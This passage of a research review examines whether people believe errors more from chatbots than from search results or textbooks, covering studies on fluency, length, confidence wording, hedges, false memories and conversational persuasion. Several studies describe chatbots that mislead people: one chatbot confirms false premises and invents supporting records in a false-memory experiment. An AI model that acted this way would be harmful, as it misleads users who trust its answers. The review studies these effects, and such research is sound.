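Equal outcomes also don't show that people trust the two tools equally. If the chatbots made half as many errors as the search results but people were twice as likely to believe them, both tools would leave people with the same number of false beliefs. The trial didn't measure how often either tool gave false information, so it can't rule this out. The overall outcome may be all that matters to a voter choosing between the tools. Luettgau and colleagues estimate that as many as 13% of eligible UK voters used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the 2024 election.

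Yu and Karatoprak Ersen (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, also found no difference, again without planting any errors. Their 194 participants each researched one of four old debates, such as whether schools should require uniforms, using either a search engine or a chatbot based on GPT-5 mini. The researchers expected the chatbot to leave people with fewer new arguments and weaker reasoning. Instead, the chatbot group listed 2.77 new arguments on average and the search group 2.58 (p = .55). The groups' critical reasoning scores were 2.82 and 2.85 out of 4, respectively.

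These topics have no correct answer, and the logs suggest that both tools gave people fairly comprehensive information, so there was little for anyone to be wrong about. The trust ratings are more relevant, although they cover everything a tool returned rather than any particular false sentence. People rated their trust in the chatbot's information at 4.18 out of 5 and in the search engine's at 4.10, so the chat format did not visibly increase trust.

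Yu and Karatoprak Ersen contrast their result with a much larger set of experiments by Melumad and Yun, which included 10,462 people and found that they developed shallower knowledge from LLM summaries than from web search. Shallower knowledge could make later errors harder to spot, though it isn't the same as false belief.

### Do links and searches help people catch errors?

If search protects people by showing them other sources, adding search results to an AI answer should make its errors less believable. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 560 Americans, using the same errors in every group. Each participant read nine AI answers to questions such as what happens if you swallow gum. Three answers were accurate, three contained a minor error and three contained a major one. For the gum question, the minor error was that swallowed gum often blocks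 the intestines, and the major one was that it wraps around the organs and tickles people into uncontrollable laughter.

One group saw only the AI's answers. Another saw each answer with screenshots of the top three Google results, and a third had to run their own search. People then rated how accurate each answer was from 1 to 5.

| Search results | Accurate answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
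|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Found by the participant | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, people rated answers with minor errors only 0.32 points below accurate ones. The difference was 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. A change in how people used the rating scale probably doesn't explain the larger differences. More extreme ratings would have raised the average for answers with minor errors further above the midpoint of 3, but it fell.

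These results support the idea that search helps by providing better information. About 91% of the search results, whether supplied to people or found by them, included at least one correct answer, and the two kinds of search reduced belief in errors about equally. Only searching for themselves made people more confident in accurate answers. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people were suspicious when the AI seemed to supply the evidence for its own answer.

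However, the protection was far from complete, because people on average still rated answers with minor errors above the midpoint, even though a correct answer was usually on the screen. Seeing search results also lowered their overall opinion of the AI from 3.55 to about 3.3 out of 5, which gives companies a reason not to make checking too easy.

No group saw the false answers presented as an ordinary web page, so the experiment can't show whether people believe an error more when it comes from an AI. It does offer a plausible explanation for at least some of the gap in the car experiment, where the search group could compare sources and the AI group had only one answer.

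Searching protects people only when the results are good. In a trial, Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues (2024) asked some people to search online before judging whether a news story was true. Others judged the same stories within the same 24 hours without being asked to search. Searching could make false stories more believable, as the paper's title indicates: *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity*. The web has had a settled answer to a question about chewing gum for years, but a search about a false news story may turn up other pages that repeat it.

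Links alone may not help much, either. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) examined how people searched for information with a chatbot. After the chatbot had given a wrong answer, the number of AI links had no detectable relationship with whether people reached the right one (p = .329). People who trusted the chatbot more did worse, and those who knew more about chatbots did better. Some participants in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* said that seeing and checking sources had made them more confident, but someone who sees a link and never opens it may also become more confident.

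### Learners with a textbook at hand

Nahar and colleagues either showed people search results or required them to search, but most chatbot users have to decide for themselves whether to check an answer. Li, Song and colleagues (2025) examined what learners do in that situation in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* Some learners used a chatbot with planted mistakes, and others used one without them.

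The 177 participants were college students and adults studying introductory statistics online. They could ask the chatbot questions while working through practice problems, and they also had an online textbook and search engines. Every reply had a button for reporting problems, and the researchers paid a small bonus for using it. Learners still had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting an error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), a press release from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25 to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60 to 66% on the same problems in the group without errors.

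The difference of at least 30 percentage points measures how much the errors harmed learning. It doesn't measure the effect of using a chatbot, because both groups used one. The experiment varied the content and kept the format the same, which is the reverse of a content-matched comparison. The textbook wasn't a comparison either, because it contained no planted errors and was provided so that learners could check the chatbot.

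The results don't show whether the chatbot misled people more than a textbook would have, because no group studied from a textbook with the same false statements. If such a group's accuracy had also fallen from 63% to 28%, the false statements alone would explain the chatbot group's drop. If it had fallen only to 45%, something about the chatbot would account for about half of that drop.

The learners' explanations don't settle whether chatbots mislead people more than textbooks do. Some learners checked a reply only if it conflicted with something they already knew, which is a poor strategy for beginners, but they might well read a textbook the same way. Others accepted answers because they assumed the chatbot knew better, and learners who trusted it less correctly reported more errors. That looks more like an effect of the chatbot, although trusting learners might have trusted a textbook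 just as much, and less trusting learners may have known more statistics.

The 15% figure may understate how often learners doubted an answer, because they could doubt one without reporting it. Still, the drop in practice scores suggests that many of the errors misled learners. Li and colleagues describe their setting as quasi-experimental, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the size of the drop.

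The errors harmed some learners more than others. Learners who were new to chatbots or were not native English speakers reported fewer errors, and practice scores fell further among women and people who knew less about statistics beforehand. It would be useful to know whether a faulty textbook harms the same people. If so, that would suggest the weakness lies in how beginners check information and has little to do with chatbots.

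Having other resources available isn't enough to make people use them. In a follow-up, Li, Song and colleagues (2026, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*) shortened the chatbot's replies. This helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more.

### Chatbots compared with textbooks

Two studies compared chatbots with textbooks directly, though neither was designed to test the same errors in both. *Impact of Multimodal and Conversational AI on Learning Outcomes and Experience* (Taneja, Singh and Goel, 2026), the closer comparison, gave all groups material from the same biology textbook, with no planted errors. The 124 participants, who had all majored in biology, spent 15 to 25 minutes studying meiosis, a form of cell division. One group used a search bar that highlighted relevant passages and images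 in the book. Another asked a chatbot questions and got text answers with links to the passages it used. A third used the same chatbot with the textbook's pictures added to its answers.

People who used the chatbot with pictures averaged 7.24 out of 10 on the final test, compared with 6.77 for those who searched the textbook and 6.55 for those who used the text-only chatbot. Neither chatbot group's score differed significantly from the textbook group's. The difference between the two chatbots was significant, but seven of the ten questions involved visuals, which favoured the version with pictures.

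People rated both chatbots as more engaging, easier to navigate and clearer than the textbook search. Taneja and colleagues suggest that an easy conversation can create an illusion of learning. That is plausible, but their survey asked about the tool and its responses, not about how much people thought they had learned, so it doesn't show whether people overestimated their learning.

This design would suit a test of errors well. If the researchers had added an error to a sentence in the textbook, every group could have received the same error, some from the page and others from the chatbot. The researchers would have had to check the chatbots' replies, though, since a model might correct the error based on its training or leave it out.

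The other study, *Can We Delegate Learning to Automation?* (Yang, Shin and colleagues, 2024), did not match the content across sources at all. Over three days, 92 university students studied three topics, one with a PDF textbook, one with Google and one with ChatGPT. The researchers planted no errors and did not analyze how many false statements the students came across.

If ChatGPT misled the students, their results didn't show any harm. They scored higher on an immediate test after using ChatGPT or Google than after using the book. When they drew maps of what they had learned, they included an average of 23.8 concepts after using ChatGPT and 18.7 after using the book. Two weeks later, the gap in test scores between ChatGPT and the book had narrowed. Yang and colleagues see this as a sign that books are better for retention, but students who had learned less from the book also had less to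 forget.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the book. The researchers disabled keyword search in the PDFs, so students had to page through them under a time limit. They also had a GPT model write the test questions, which may have favoured students who had learned the material in ChatGPT's terms. And the test had only nine questions, so it could detect a false belief only if one of them covered it.

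Still, the results are reassuring compared with what teachers expected. Of the 75 educators Yang and colleagues surveyed beforehand, 39 chose books as the most effective source for a student working alone and only 9 chose chatbots. Many of the educators worried about hallucinations. For introductory material on the solar system, sampling and databases, any errors ChatGPT made were not common or convincing enough to cancel out its advantages.

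### The missing experiment

No published experiment appears to have planted identical errors in a textbook and a chatbot. A preprint on students' writing, *ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info*, comes close in one respect, because both groups saw the same errors. All 98 students wrote a text based on two articles, one written by experts and one generated by ChatGPT. Half wrote alone and half had help from ChatGPT.

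Students with ChatGPT's help used more correct information from both articles, by 0.64 standard deviations for the experts' article and 0.95 for ChatGPT's. The experiment found no difference in how much incorrect information they took from the ChatGPT article, but with 49 people in each group it could easily have missed an effect smaller than half a standard deviation.

The experiment can't show whether students trust a chatbot's text more than an expert's. For that, some students would need to read a false statement in the experts' article while others read the same statement in ChatGPT's. Even that version would test the effect of authorship and not of a live chat, because both articles were finished texts.

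*AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compares a real three-round dialogue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to a textbook-style passage, with each learner's session dealing with the misconception they held most strongly. But the aim was to correct misconceptions, so both formats were meant to be accurate. The dialogue also addressed the misconception directly, while the passage did so only indirectly, and this difference in content could explain a better result for the dialogue.

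The missing experiment could turn out either way. A textbook's reputation could make a false sentence more convincing than it would be in a chat. But encyclopedias had the best reputation in Anderl's experiments and still didn't have the most credible answers, so reputation might not matter much once people are reading a particular sentence.

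## Does fluent and confident wording make an error more believable?

People are more likely to accept a wrong AI answer when it sounds confident, and longer answers make them more confident that the AI is right. The evidence that easy reading or polished prose makes errors more believable is much weaker, even though fluency is a common explanation for why chatbots convince people. "Fluent" can mean easy to read, polished, long or confident. A chatbot's answer often has all of these qualities, so the most useful experiments keep the claim fixed and change only one of them.

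### Easy reading

According to the usual account of processing fluency, readers notice that a sentence was easy to take in but not why, and mistake the ease for a sign of truth. *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect* describes this as a learned habit, because statements that are easy to process do tend to be true. A question about the capital of France has many wrong answers but only one right one, so people hear the right one most often and recognise it most easily. People go wrong when the ease comes from something unrelated to truth, such as the colour of the letters.

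Reber and Schwarz (1999), in *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, showed 229 students 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white screen. Some statements were in red or blue, which were easy to read, and others were in paler colours such as yellow. The students judged the easy-to-read statements true more often, but the effect was small, about 0.13 standard deviations. If ratings on a seven-point scale had a standard deviation of 1.5, that would be 0.2 points.

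Unkelbach supported the idea of a learned habit in 2007 by reversing the effect. He trained people on easy statements, always showing the false ones in strong colours and the true ones in faint colours. When they then saw statements they couldn't judge from knowledge, they tended to believe the faint ones more.

However, the basic effect of colour may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) reports two experiments in which people read high-contrast statements faster but were no more likely to believe them. When Aktepe and Heck combined these results with those of earlier studies, the effect looked less robust than researchers had thought.

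Repeating a claim has a more dependable effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (2026). After correcting for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, they found that people rated repeated statements as truer by 0.37 standard deviations (95% interval 0.30 to 0.44).

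That figure may include more than ease of reading, because repetition can also be evidence. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* uses a formal model to show that people form more accurate beliefs by trusting repeated statements more, if the source is usually right but sometimes makes errors. For example, a friend who occasionally misremembers a date is unlikely to give the same wrong date on two separate days. A chatbot that states a claim twice in one answer gives the reader no such evidence, though the claim may still feel more familiar the second time.

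Ease of reading alone seems unlikely to explain much of the trust people place in chatbots. Most web pages are legible too, and Anderl's participants found the same sentences about equally easy to read in a chat and in an encyclopedia.

### Polished style

Polished wording is harder to test than colour, because editing a sentence often changes what it claims. For example, an editor could change "From what I've read, most people might not need these pills" to "Most patients do not need these tablets." The new version is smoother, but it drops two signs of doubt. If readers believe it more, the reason could be the style or the stronger claim.

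Experiments on specific features of style have had mixed results. McGlone and Tofighbakhsh found in 2000 that people judged rhyming statements truer than non-rhyming versions. Other researchers found that concrete wording seemed truer than abstract wording, but Henderson tried to replicate this in two thesis experiments, and neither showed an effect large enough to meet the thesis's own standard for a meaningful one.

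Comparisons between AI-written and expert-written text usually vary the content as well as the polish. Suppose a doctor answers a question in 50 words and mentions one side effect, while a chatbot uses 200 words and mentions five. Readers who find the chatbot more credible may be responding to the extra information. To isolate style, researchers could have a chatbot rewrite the doctor's answer, check that the rewrite keeps every claim and expression of doubt, and show both versions under the same label.

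In the comparison by Huschens and colleagues, which lacked this kind of matching, people found ChatGPT's texts clearer and more engaging than Wikipedia's, but no more competent or trustworthy.

In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) asked people to evaluate answers from several LLMs over three rounds. They concluded that as the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and failed to catch well-formed wrong answers. But the evaluators did not see the same wrong answers in clumsy prose. They might have missed those errors too, because mistakes are harder to find in dense material, however well it is written.

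### Length

The evidence on length is stronger. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 179 Americans to estimate the probability that an LLM's answers were correct. Each person judged 40 answers, either to multiple-choice questions on academic subjects or to trivia questions. The researchers varied how long the explanation was and how confident it sounded, but kept the answer the same. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. A third version, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a statement of how sure the model was.

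People were more confident in answers with long explanations than in those with short ones. The Bayes factor was 25, which means the data were 25 times as likely if length affected confidence as if it didn't. People were also more confident in answers with short explanations than in those with none (Bayes factor over 100).

Longer explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. On the ranking measure that Higham recommends, people scored 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 without any, where 0.5 is guessing. So, like Chat A in the earlier worked example, longer explanations made both right and wrong answers more believable.

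The long explanations also contained more reasoning, so this doesn't test length alone. Readers might reasonably have more confidence in an answer that comes with reasons, even if they can't judge how good the reasons are. Repetition may have contributed too, since one typical explanation, about colliding carts, stated its answer in both its first and last sentences.

Padding an existing text comes closer to isolating the effect of length. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, took ten reviews of papers submitted to NeurIPS, a large AI conference, and expanded them from an average of 268 words to 755 without adding anything useful. For example, they repeated the reviewer's summary in other sections and pasted in the abstract of the paper under review. 458 people who had reviewed for the conference each rated either the original or the padded version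 of one review. The originals averaged 3.73 out of 7 for quality, and the padded versions averaged 4.29.

These readers were experts in the field, so the result doesn't just reflect beginners struggling with difficult material. But they were rating the quality of a review, not the truth of a claim. Their ratings rose most for how completely the review seemed to cover what it should, which is the quality easiest to fake with padding. The gain in how well the reviewer seemed to understand the paper was less than a third as large.

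### Expressed confidence

Confident wording had a strong effect in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment. People were more confident in an answer when the model's wording was "somewhat sure" than when it was "not sure", and more confident still when it was "sure" (Bayes factors over 100 for each step).

Some of these versions differed in more than tone, because the LLM wrote the explanations and sometimes made up reasons to doubt its answers. For example, it correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together have the same velocity afterwards, but a hedged version included a bad argument against this answer, that the carts might be moving in different directions. The nine-word versions avoid this problem because they contain no reasoning.

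*Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) also tested short phrases, using simulated trivia answers. People relied on an answer 4% of the time when it began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 68% of the time after "I would answer it's" and 96% after "I am certain it's". All the published percentages are multiples of four, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase. Small differences between similar phrases could therefore be chance, but the difference between the doubtful and certain phrases is far too large to be.

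### "I'm not sure, but"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes a more realistic test, in which 404 Americans answered eight yes-or-no medical questions. Most of them also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The researchers had adapted these from real Microsoft Copilot answers, and four were right and four were wrong. One group saw no hedges. Two other groups saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers. One of these groups saw first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", and the other saw impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The hedge replaced the opening "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the text stayed the same.

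People in the "I'm not sure" group agreed with the AI 74.8% of the time, compared with 80.9% in the group without hedges. The impersonal phrases had a smaller, non-significant effect. The table shows how often participants' final answers were correct, depending on whether the AI was right. The figures are model estimates from an analysis that the researchers describe as exploratory.

| What participants saw | AI right | AI wrong |
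|---|---|---|
| No AI answers | 77.9% | 64.7% |
| AI answers, no hedges in the group | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answer without a hedge | 92.2% | 43.6% |
| "I'm not sure" group, answer with a hedge | 89.2% | 52.0% |
| "It's not clear" group, answer without a hedge | 94.8% | 32.8% |
| "It's not clear" group, answer with a hedge | 83.1% | 48.0% |

Most of the harm came from the wrong answers themselves, which cut accuracy from 64.7% to 33.0% when they came without a hedge. A hedge reduces overreliance but leaves much of it in place, since even people who read "I'm not sure" did worse than those who saw no AI answer.

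The "I'm not sure" hedge probably made people more cautious in general, rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. It reduced acceptance of wrong answers by about 8 percentage points and of right ones by only 3. But almost everyone accepted the right answers, so a small drop in percentage points can reflect a fairly large change in attitude. The hedge reduced the odds of acceptance (the number of people who accepted an answer for each person who rejected it) by about 30% in both cases. Because it was placed at random, general caution is the only direct effect it could be expected to have.

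Caution can still be useful if people can check the answer. Participants in the "I'm not sure" group could search the internet, and they reported doing so for 34% of the answers with hedges and 23% of those without. Steyvers's participants had little else to rely on when they doubted an answer. When they overruled the LLM on a multiple-choice question, they were right 33% of the time, but they would have been right 39% of the time if they had kept its answers to those questions.

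### When rhetoric changes the facts

A newer experiment tested broader differences in how an AI presents its advice, but the facts in the advice changed along with the wording. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) had 98 people judge whether 40 claims were true. For each claim, participants could ask the AI for advice and then revise their answer. The advice came in eight styles, including a direct statement of the evidence, a step-by-step explanation and a set of probing questions.

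Sabouri and colleagues found that people's accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% after it. Step-by-step explanations raised it by about 22 percentage points, while probing questions did not improve it significantly. But people became more confident in their answers with every style of advice, including the questions. The researchers conclude that advice can make people more certain without improving their judgement.

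These results can't show how rhetoric alone affects belief, because the facts sometimes changed with the style. For the false claim that Martin Van Buren was the tenth US president, the original evidence included the fact that he was the eighth, but the advice in one style left it out. Each style also had its own five claims, so some styles may have had claims that were easier to correct. The rise in confidence is also hard to interpret. Thinking about a claim a second time may be enough to make people surer of their answers, and no comparison group reconsidered its answers without advice.

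### Is confidence part of the content?

Saying "I'm sure" sets a confident tone, but it also makes a claim about how reliable an answer is. Most people sensibly take a friend who is sure that a train leaves at nine more seriously than one who is guessing. The results on hedges look like evidence that people fall for a confident tone, but they could also reflect a sensible response to that claim.

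Suppose a reader has 100 answers from a chatbot and expects 60 to be true. The reader also assumes the chatbot sounds sure in 80% of true answers and 40% of false ones. It would then sound sure in 48 true answers and 16 false ones, so a confident answer would have a 75% chance of being true. The reader would be right to believe it more than the average answer.

Suppose the chatbot sounds sure in 80% of its false answers too. That makes 48 true and 32 false answers that sound sure, so a confident answer is true 60% of the time, no more often than any other. The reader is now 15 percentage points too confident. The reader reasoned soundly but wrongly assumed that the chatbot's confidence was well calibrated, meaning that it matched how often the chatbot was right.

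Steyvers and colleagues found that LLMs' wording conveys less about whether an answer is right than the models' internal probabilities could. The probability that a model assigned internally to its answer separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.75 to 0.78 on the measure above, while people who read the model's normal explanations scored only about 0.59 to 0.60. When the researchers analysed only the judgements for which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, people's scores improved. The models were from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may express doubt differently, but the result suggests that people can use expressions of confidence sensibly when those expressions match the model's internal confidence.

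Participants in Kim and colleagues' study also seem to have treated hedges as information. When asked why the system expressed uncertainty, 102 of the 186 people in the hedged groups said it had been unable to answer the question, for instance because it had found conflicting sources. Only a few thought it was trying to seem human or avoid liability.

Readers could still respond irrationally to tone, giving confident wording more weight than even a well-calibrated source deserves. Researchers could test for this by telling people that a computer had assigned the words "sure" and "not sure" to the answers at random. If people still believed the "sure" answers more, the tone itself would be affecting them. Without such a test, expressed confidence should be treated as part of the content, and a fair comparison between a chatbot and a web page should present the same claims with the same degree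 of certainty in both.

Ease of reading is a matter of form, and so is polish if the editing doesn't change the claims or the doubts expressed about them. Length is also form when it comes from padding, but extra reasons are content. Form alone can still give readers a hint about reliability. A long, polished text used to take a person considerable effort, and someone who made that effort had perhaps checked the facts too. An LLM can polish a false answer as easily as a true one, so readers who still rely on that hint will give its errors too much credit.

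### Wording without conversation

These experiments on length and confidence did not involve conversation, so the same sentences could also seem more credible in a textbook or on a help page.

Wording could still make chatbots more misleading in practice if they write longer or more confident answers than people would find elsewhere. Steyvers and colleagues suggest that training may encourage this. Developers train LLMs on people's preferences between answers, and people tend to prefer longer, more detailed explanations. A chatbot's wrong answer may therefore be more convincing than a hesitant forum post with the same mistake.

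## Does back-and-forth dialogue add anything to the information it delivers?

Back-and-forth dialogue probably adds a little to the effect of the information it delivers, but most of the effect comes from the information itself. When the content is true, fixed text has most of the effect of a live chatbot, and in one large trial it did at least as well. When the content is false, chatbots have misled people more than fixed text has. However, in the experiment that shows most clearly why, the chatbot also repeated the falsehoods and vouched for them, which the fixed text didn't do.

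People in these experiments typed their own messages and received live replies. The comparisons of chat windows with static pages used screenshots and recordings instead.

### False memories of an article and a robbery

Two experiments by overlapping teams tested whether a chatbot could make people remember things that never happened. Memory is a different measure from credibility, because people can absorb a false detail without considering whether its source is believable.

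In *Slip Through the Chat*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025) had 180 people read an article. Participants then read a summary of it, discussed it with a chatbot, or did neither. The summary and the chatbot each had an honest and a misleading version. The misleading summary increased false memories, and the misleading chatbot increased them significantly more.

The honest versions show whether chatting about an article distorts memory even when nobody adds anything false. But comparing the two misleading versions is fair only if both present the same false details equally often. A summary states each false detail a fixed number of times. A chatbot that writes its replies live may repeat a detail whenever the person asks about it, so one person may read it once and another five times. More false memories in the chatbot group could therefore come from repetition, which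 also makes claims seem truer in static text.

In an earlier experiment, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (*Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, 2024) showed 200 people a silent security video of an armed robbery. Everyone except a control group then answered 25 yes-or-no questions about it. Five of the questions had false premises. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car, although the robbers had arrived on foot.

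One group answered questions on an online form. A second group answered the same questions from a scripted chatbot, which moved on after each answer without commenting. A third group used a generative chatbot, based on GPT-4, which commented on each answer before moving on. The researchers told both chatbot groups that they were talking to an AI police chatbot.

Everyone then took a memory test, and the researchers counted a false memory whenever someone leaned towards "yes" on one of the five false details. The table shows the average share of those details that people misremembered.

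| Questions asked by | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Online form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

On the same day, the generative chatbot had produced 1.7 times as many false memories as the form (p = .0115).

The scripted chatbot gives the fairest test of the chat format because it asked exactly the same questions as the form. The rate of false memories was 5 percentage points higher with the chatbot than with the form, but the difference was not significant (p = .594). With only 50 people in each group, the results are compatible with anything from about 3 points fewer false memories to 14 points more. Taking turns in a chat window without getting any real answers might therefore have no effect or a fairly large one.

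The bigger step, almost 10 points, came when the chatbot began to reply (p = .0395), and the replies contained more false content. In one conversation, a participant agreed that there was a camera where the robbers left the car. The chatbot confirmed this, mentioned the car again and added that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The car came up three times in this chat but only once on the form, as an assumption in a question. The second time it came up in the chat, what looked like a police system stated it as a fact.

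Extra mentions like these could explain the result. People who had answered no misleading questions misremembered 10.8% of the false details, and a single mention on the form doubled that rate. If the further mentions in the chatbot's replies had together raised the rate by slightly less than the first mention did, they would account for the whole gap between the two chatbots.

The chatbot's replies also supplied supposed evidence. When one participant doubted that any of the robbers had a tattoo, the chatbot wrote that this did not match the records and that only a few people had noticed the tattoo. The participant later reported seeing one. A sensible witness might defer to police records whether they read about them in a chat or a letter.

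Some of this feedback depended on what the person had just said. A printed page can't respond to a reader's answer, but an ordinary online form can, and Chan and colleagues did not have a group that received the chatbot's comments on the form. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of a live exchange from the effect of reading a falsehood again with false evidence attached.

The gap also narrowed over time. After a week, the form group had caught up with the scripted chatbot group, and the generative chatbot group's lead over the form group had fallen from about 15 points to under 8. A simple t-test on the published averages gives a p-value of about .10 for the remaining difference. Even the control group misremembered almost twice as many details as before, perhaps because the details had appeared in the first memory test.

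### Interactivity and tailoring

A chatbot can persuade people because they can answer back (interactivity) or because its reply addresses their particular reasons (tailoring). In a chat, it is easy to mistake the effect of one for the effect of the other.

An answer can be tailored to someone without a conversation. If a patient writes to a clinic that blood pressure tablets made a relative dizzy, for example, a doctor can reply with a single letter about dizziness. The scripted robbery interview was close to the opposite, because people took turns with the chatbot but nothing they typed changed what it asked next.

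Tailoring changes the information itself. The letter about dizziness contains facts that a general leaflet might leave out, so if it persuades more patients than the leaflet, its better-chosen content is part of the reason. Interactivity can work in other ways, by letting people raise objections as they think of them, making them put their thoughts into words, and possibly making them feel heard.

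Researchers could also use the letter to test the effects of dialogue and tailoring separately. Comparing it with a live consultation that covered the same points would show what the exchange adds. Sending the same letter to a patient with a different worry would show what tailoring adds, because the letter would no longer address that patient's concern.

### Removing one feature at a time

Among studies of true content, *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) comes closest to separating the effect of dialogue from that of the information it delivers. Its two experiments included 2,193 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Participants described the theory and explained why they found it convincing. An AI model restated their belief in a sentence, and they rated their confidence in that sentence from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). They then had three rounds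 of conversation with an AI that argued against the theory, and rated the sentence again.

In the first experiment, the full dialogue reduced belief by 10.9 points (95% interval 8.7 to 13.1), from 80.5 to 69.6. Other groups received versions of the dialogue with one feature changed. The second experiment repeated the full dialogue with a newer model, GPT-5.2, and compared it with a single message and with a chat about pets, firefighters or the medical system.

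| Experiment | Version | Fall in belief | Difference from full dialogue (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Full dialogue | 10.9 | |
| 1 | AI informs but doesn't try to persuade | 11.6 | +0.6 (−3.7 to 4.9) |
| 1 | AI keeps its replies short | 13.8 | +2.7 (−1.5 to 6.9) |
| 1 | Participants expect a debate | 11.9 | +0.7 (−3.6 to 4.9) |
| 1 | Participants know the AI will try to persuade them | 9.1 | −1.8 (−6.1 to 2.5) |
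| 1 | Rated sentence leaves out the participant's evidence | 13.3 | +2.3 (−1.6 to 6.1) |
| 1 | First rating comes before participants give details | 10.3 | −0.8 (−4.9 to 3.4) |
| 1 | AI avoids facts and arguments | 3.8 | −7.2 (−11.4 to −2.8) |
| 2 | Full dialogue | 14.6 | |
| 2 | Single tailored message | 11.8 | −2.8 (−5.7 to 0.1) |
| 2 | Chat about an unrelated topic | 1.4 | −13.1 (−16.5 to −9.7) |

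(The differences take account of people's starting beliefs, so they don't exactly match the falls.)

Among the versions that still argued against the theory, only the one without facts and arguments was clearly weaker. The other features may still matter somewhat, because the intervals are wide and each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect. But each of the other versions in that experiment had at least a 97% probability of retaining half or more of the full effect.

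The version without facts helps isolate the effect of dialogue, because the AI still responded to what people wrote, told them that the theory was false and built about as much rapport as in the full version. It used stories, analogies and appeals to empathy instead of evidence. Belief fell by only 3.8 points (1.4 to 6.3). It also fell by 1.4 points among people who chatted about an unrelated topic, so conversation, sympathy and plain disagreement may together have lowered belief by only two or three points. This estimate is rough because the two figures come from different experiments with different AI models.

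"Facts" here is shorthand for several things. Costello and colleagues told the AI to avoid counterevidence, critical thinking and alternative explanations, and it also stopped citing sources, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered most.

### What a single message keeps and loses

In the single-message version, the AI read the reasons a participant had written and answered them once, and the participant couldn't reply. This kept the tailoring but reduced the exchange to one answer.

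Belief fell by 10.3 points more with the single message than with the unrelated chat (interval 6.9 to 13.7). The message alone produced an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect (interval 58% to 101%). Further exchange therefore accounts for an estimated fifth of the effect, though the interval allows for anything from none to about two-fifths.

Even that fifth may come from the dialogue's extra claims rather than the back-and-forth. The three AI messages in the full dialogue together contained an average of 44.1 factual claims, while the single message contained 19.0. A longer single message with all 44 claims might have had as large an effect.

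The number of claims may not matter much. In the first experiment, asking the AI to be brief cut its claims by about a third without any detectable loss of effect. Across both experiments, conversations with a larger number of concrete factual claims were not followed by larger falls in belief. This second result is only a correlation, and the AI may have offered more evidence to people who kept resisting. Both explanations for the gap remain open.

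Uneven dropout may also have favoured the full dialogue. About 5% of the dialogue's participants left before the final rating, compared with 0.8% of those who got the single message, and people who found the conversation annoying may have been more likely to leave. If everyone who left had kept their original belief, the dialogue's effect would be 12.5 points and the single message's effect would be 10.3 points, or 82% as large.

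No version of the experiments removed only the tailoring. Every argument against a conspiracy theory answered reasons the participant had given, so the experiments can't show how much worse a general fact sheet would have done. Costello and colleagues suggest that AI is good at this task because it has enough information to answer almost any reason a believer might give. If so, tailoring works mainly by selecting the right facts. Participants who changed their minds mostly credited facts, evidence and logic that addressed their own claims, though people don't always know what persuaded them.

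### Election rumours in an article and a chat

In a trial of prebunking against election rumours, a chatbot did no better than a fixed text, even though it could converse with readers and tailor its replies to each of them. Prebunking means refuting a false claim before people read it in full. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,432 registered voters for the study, *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, in the days before the 2024 US presidential election.

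GPT-4o wrote articles refuting rumours about non-citizens voting or dead people on the voter rolls. Some participants read the articles, and others discussed the rumours with a chatbot. The chatbot worked from the articles and followed a script so that it covered the same points. It could also answer questions using official election facts and its general knowledge. Control groups read or chatted about other voting topics. Everyone then read real articles that spread the rumours and rated their agreement with them from 0 to 10.

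In a simple model comparing the formats, the article lowered agreement by 0.66 points and the chatbot by 0.29. The difference of 0.37 just misses statistical significance, with a 95% interval from about zero to 0.74. Linegar and colleagues had predicted that the chatbot would work better. They treat the comparison as secondary because they assigned only about a tenth of participants, 624 people, to articles. Even so, the interval suggests that the chatbot was unlikely to have reduced belief in the rumours more than the article did.

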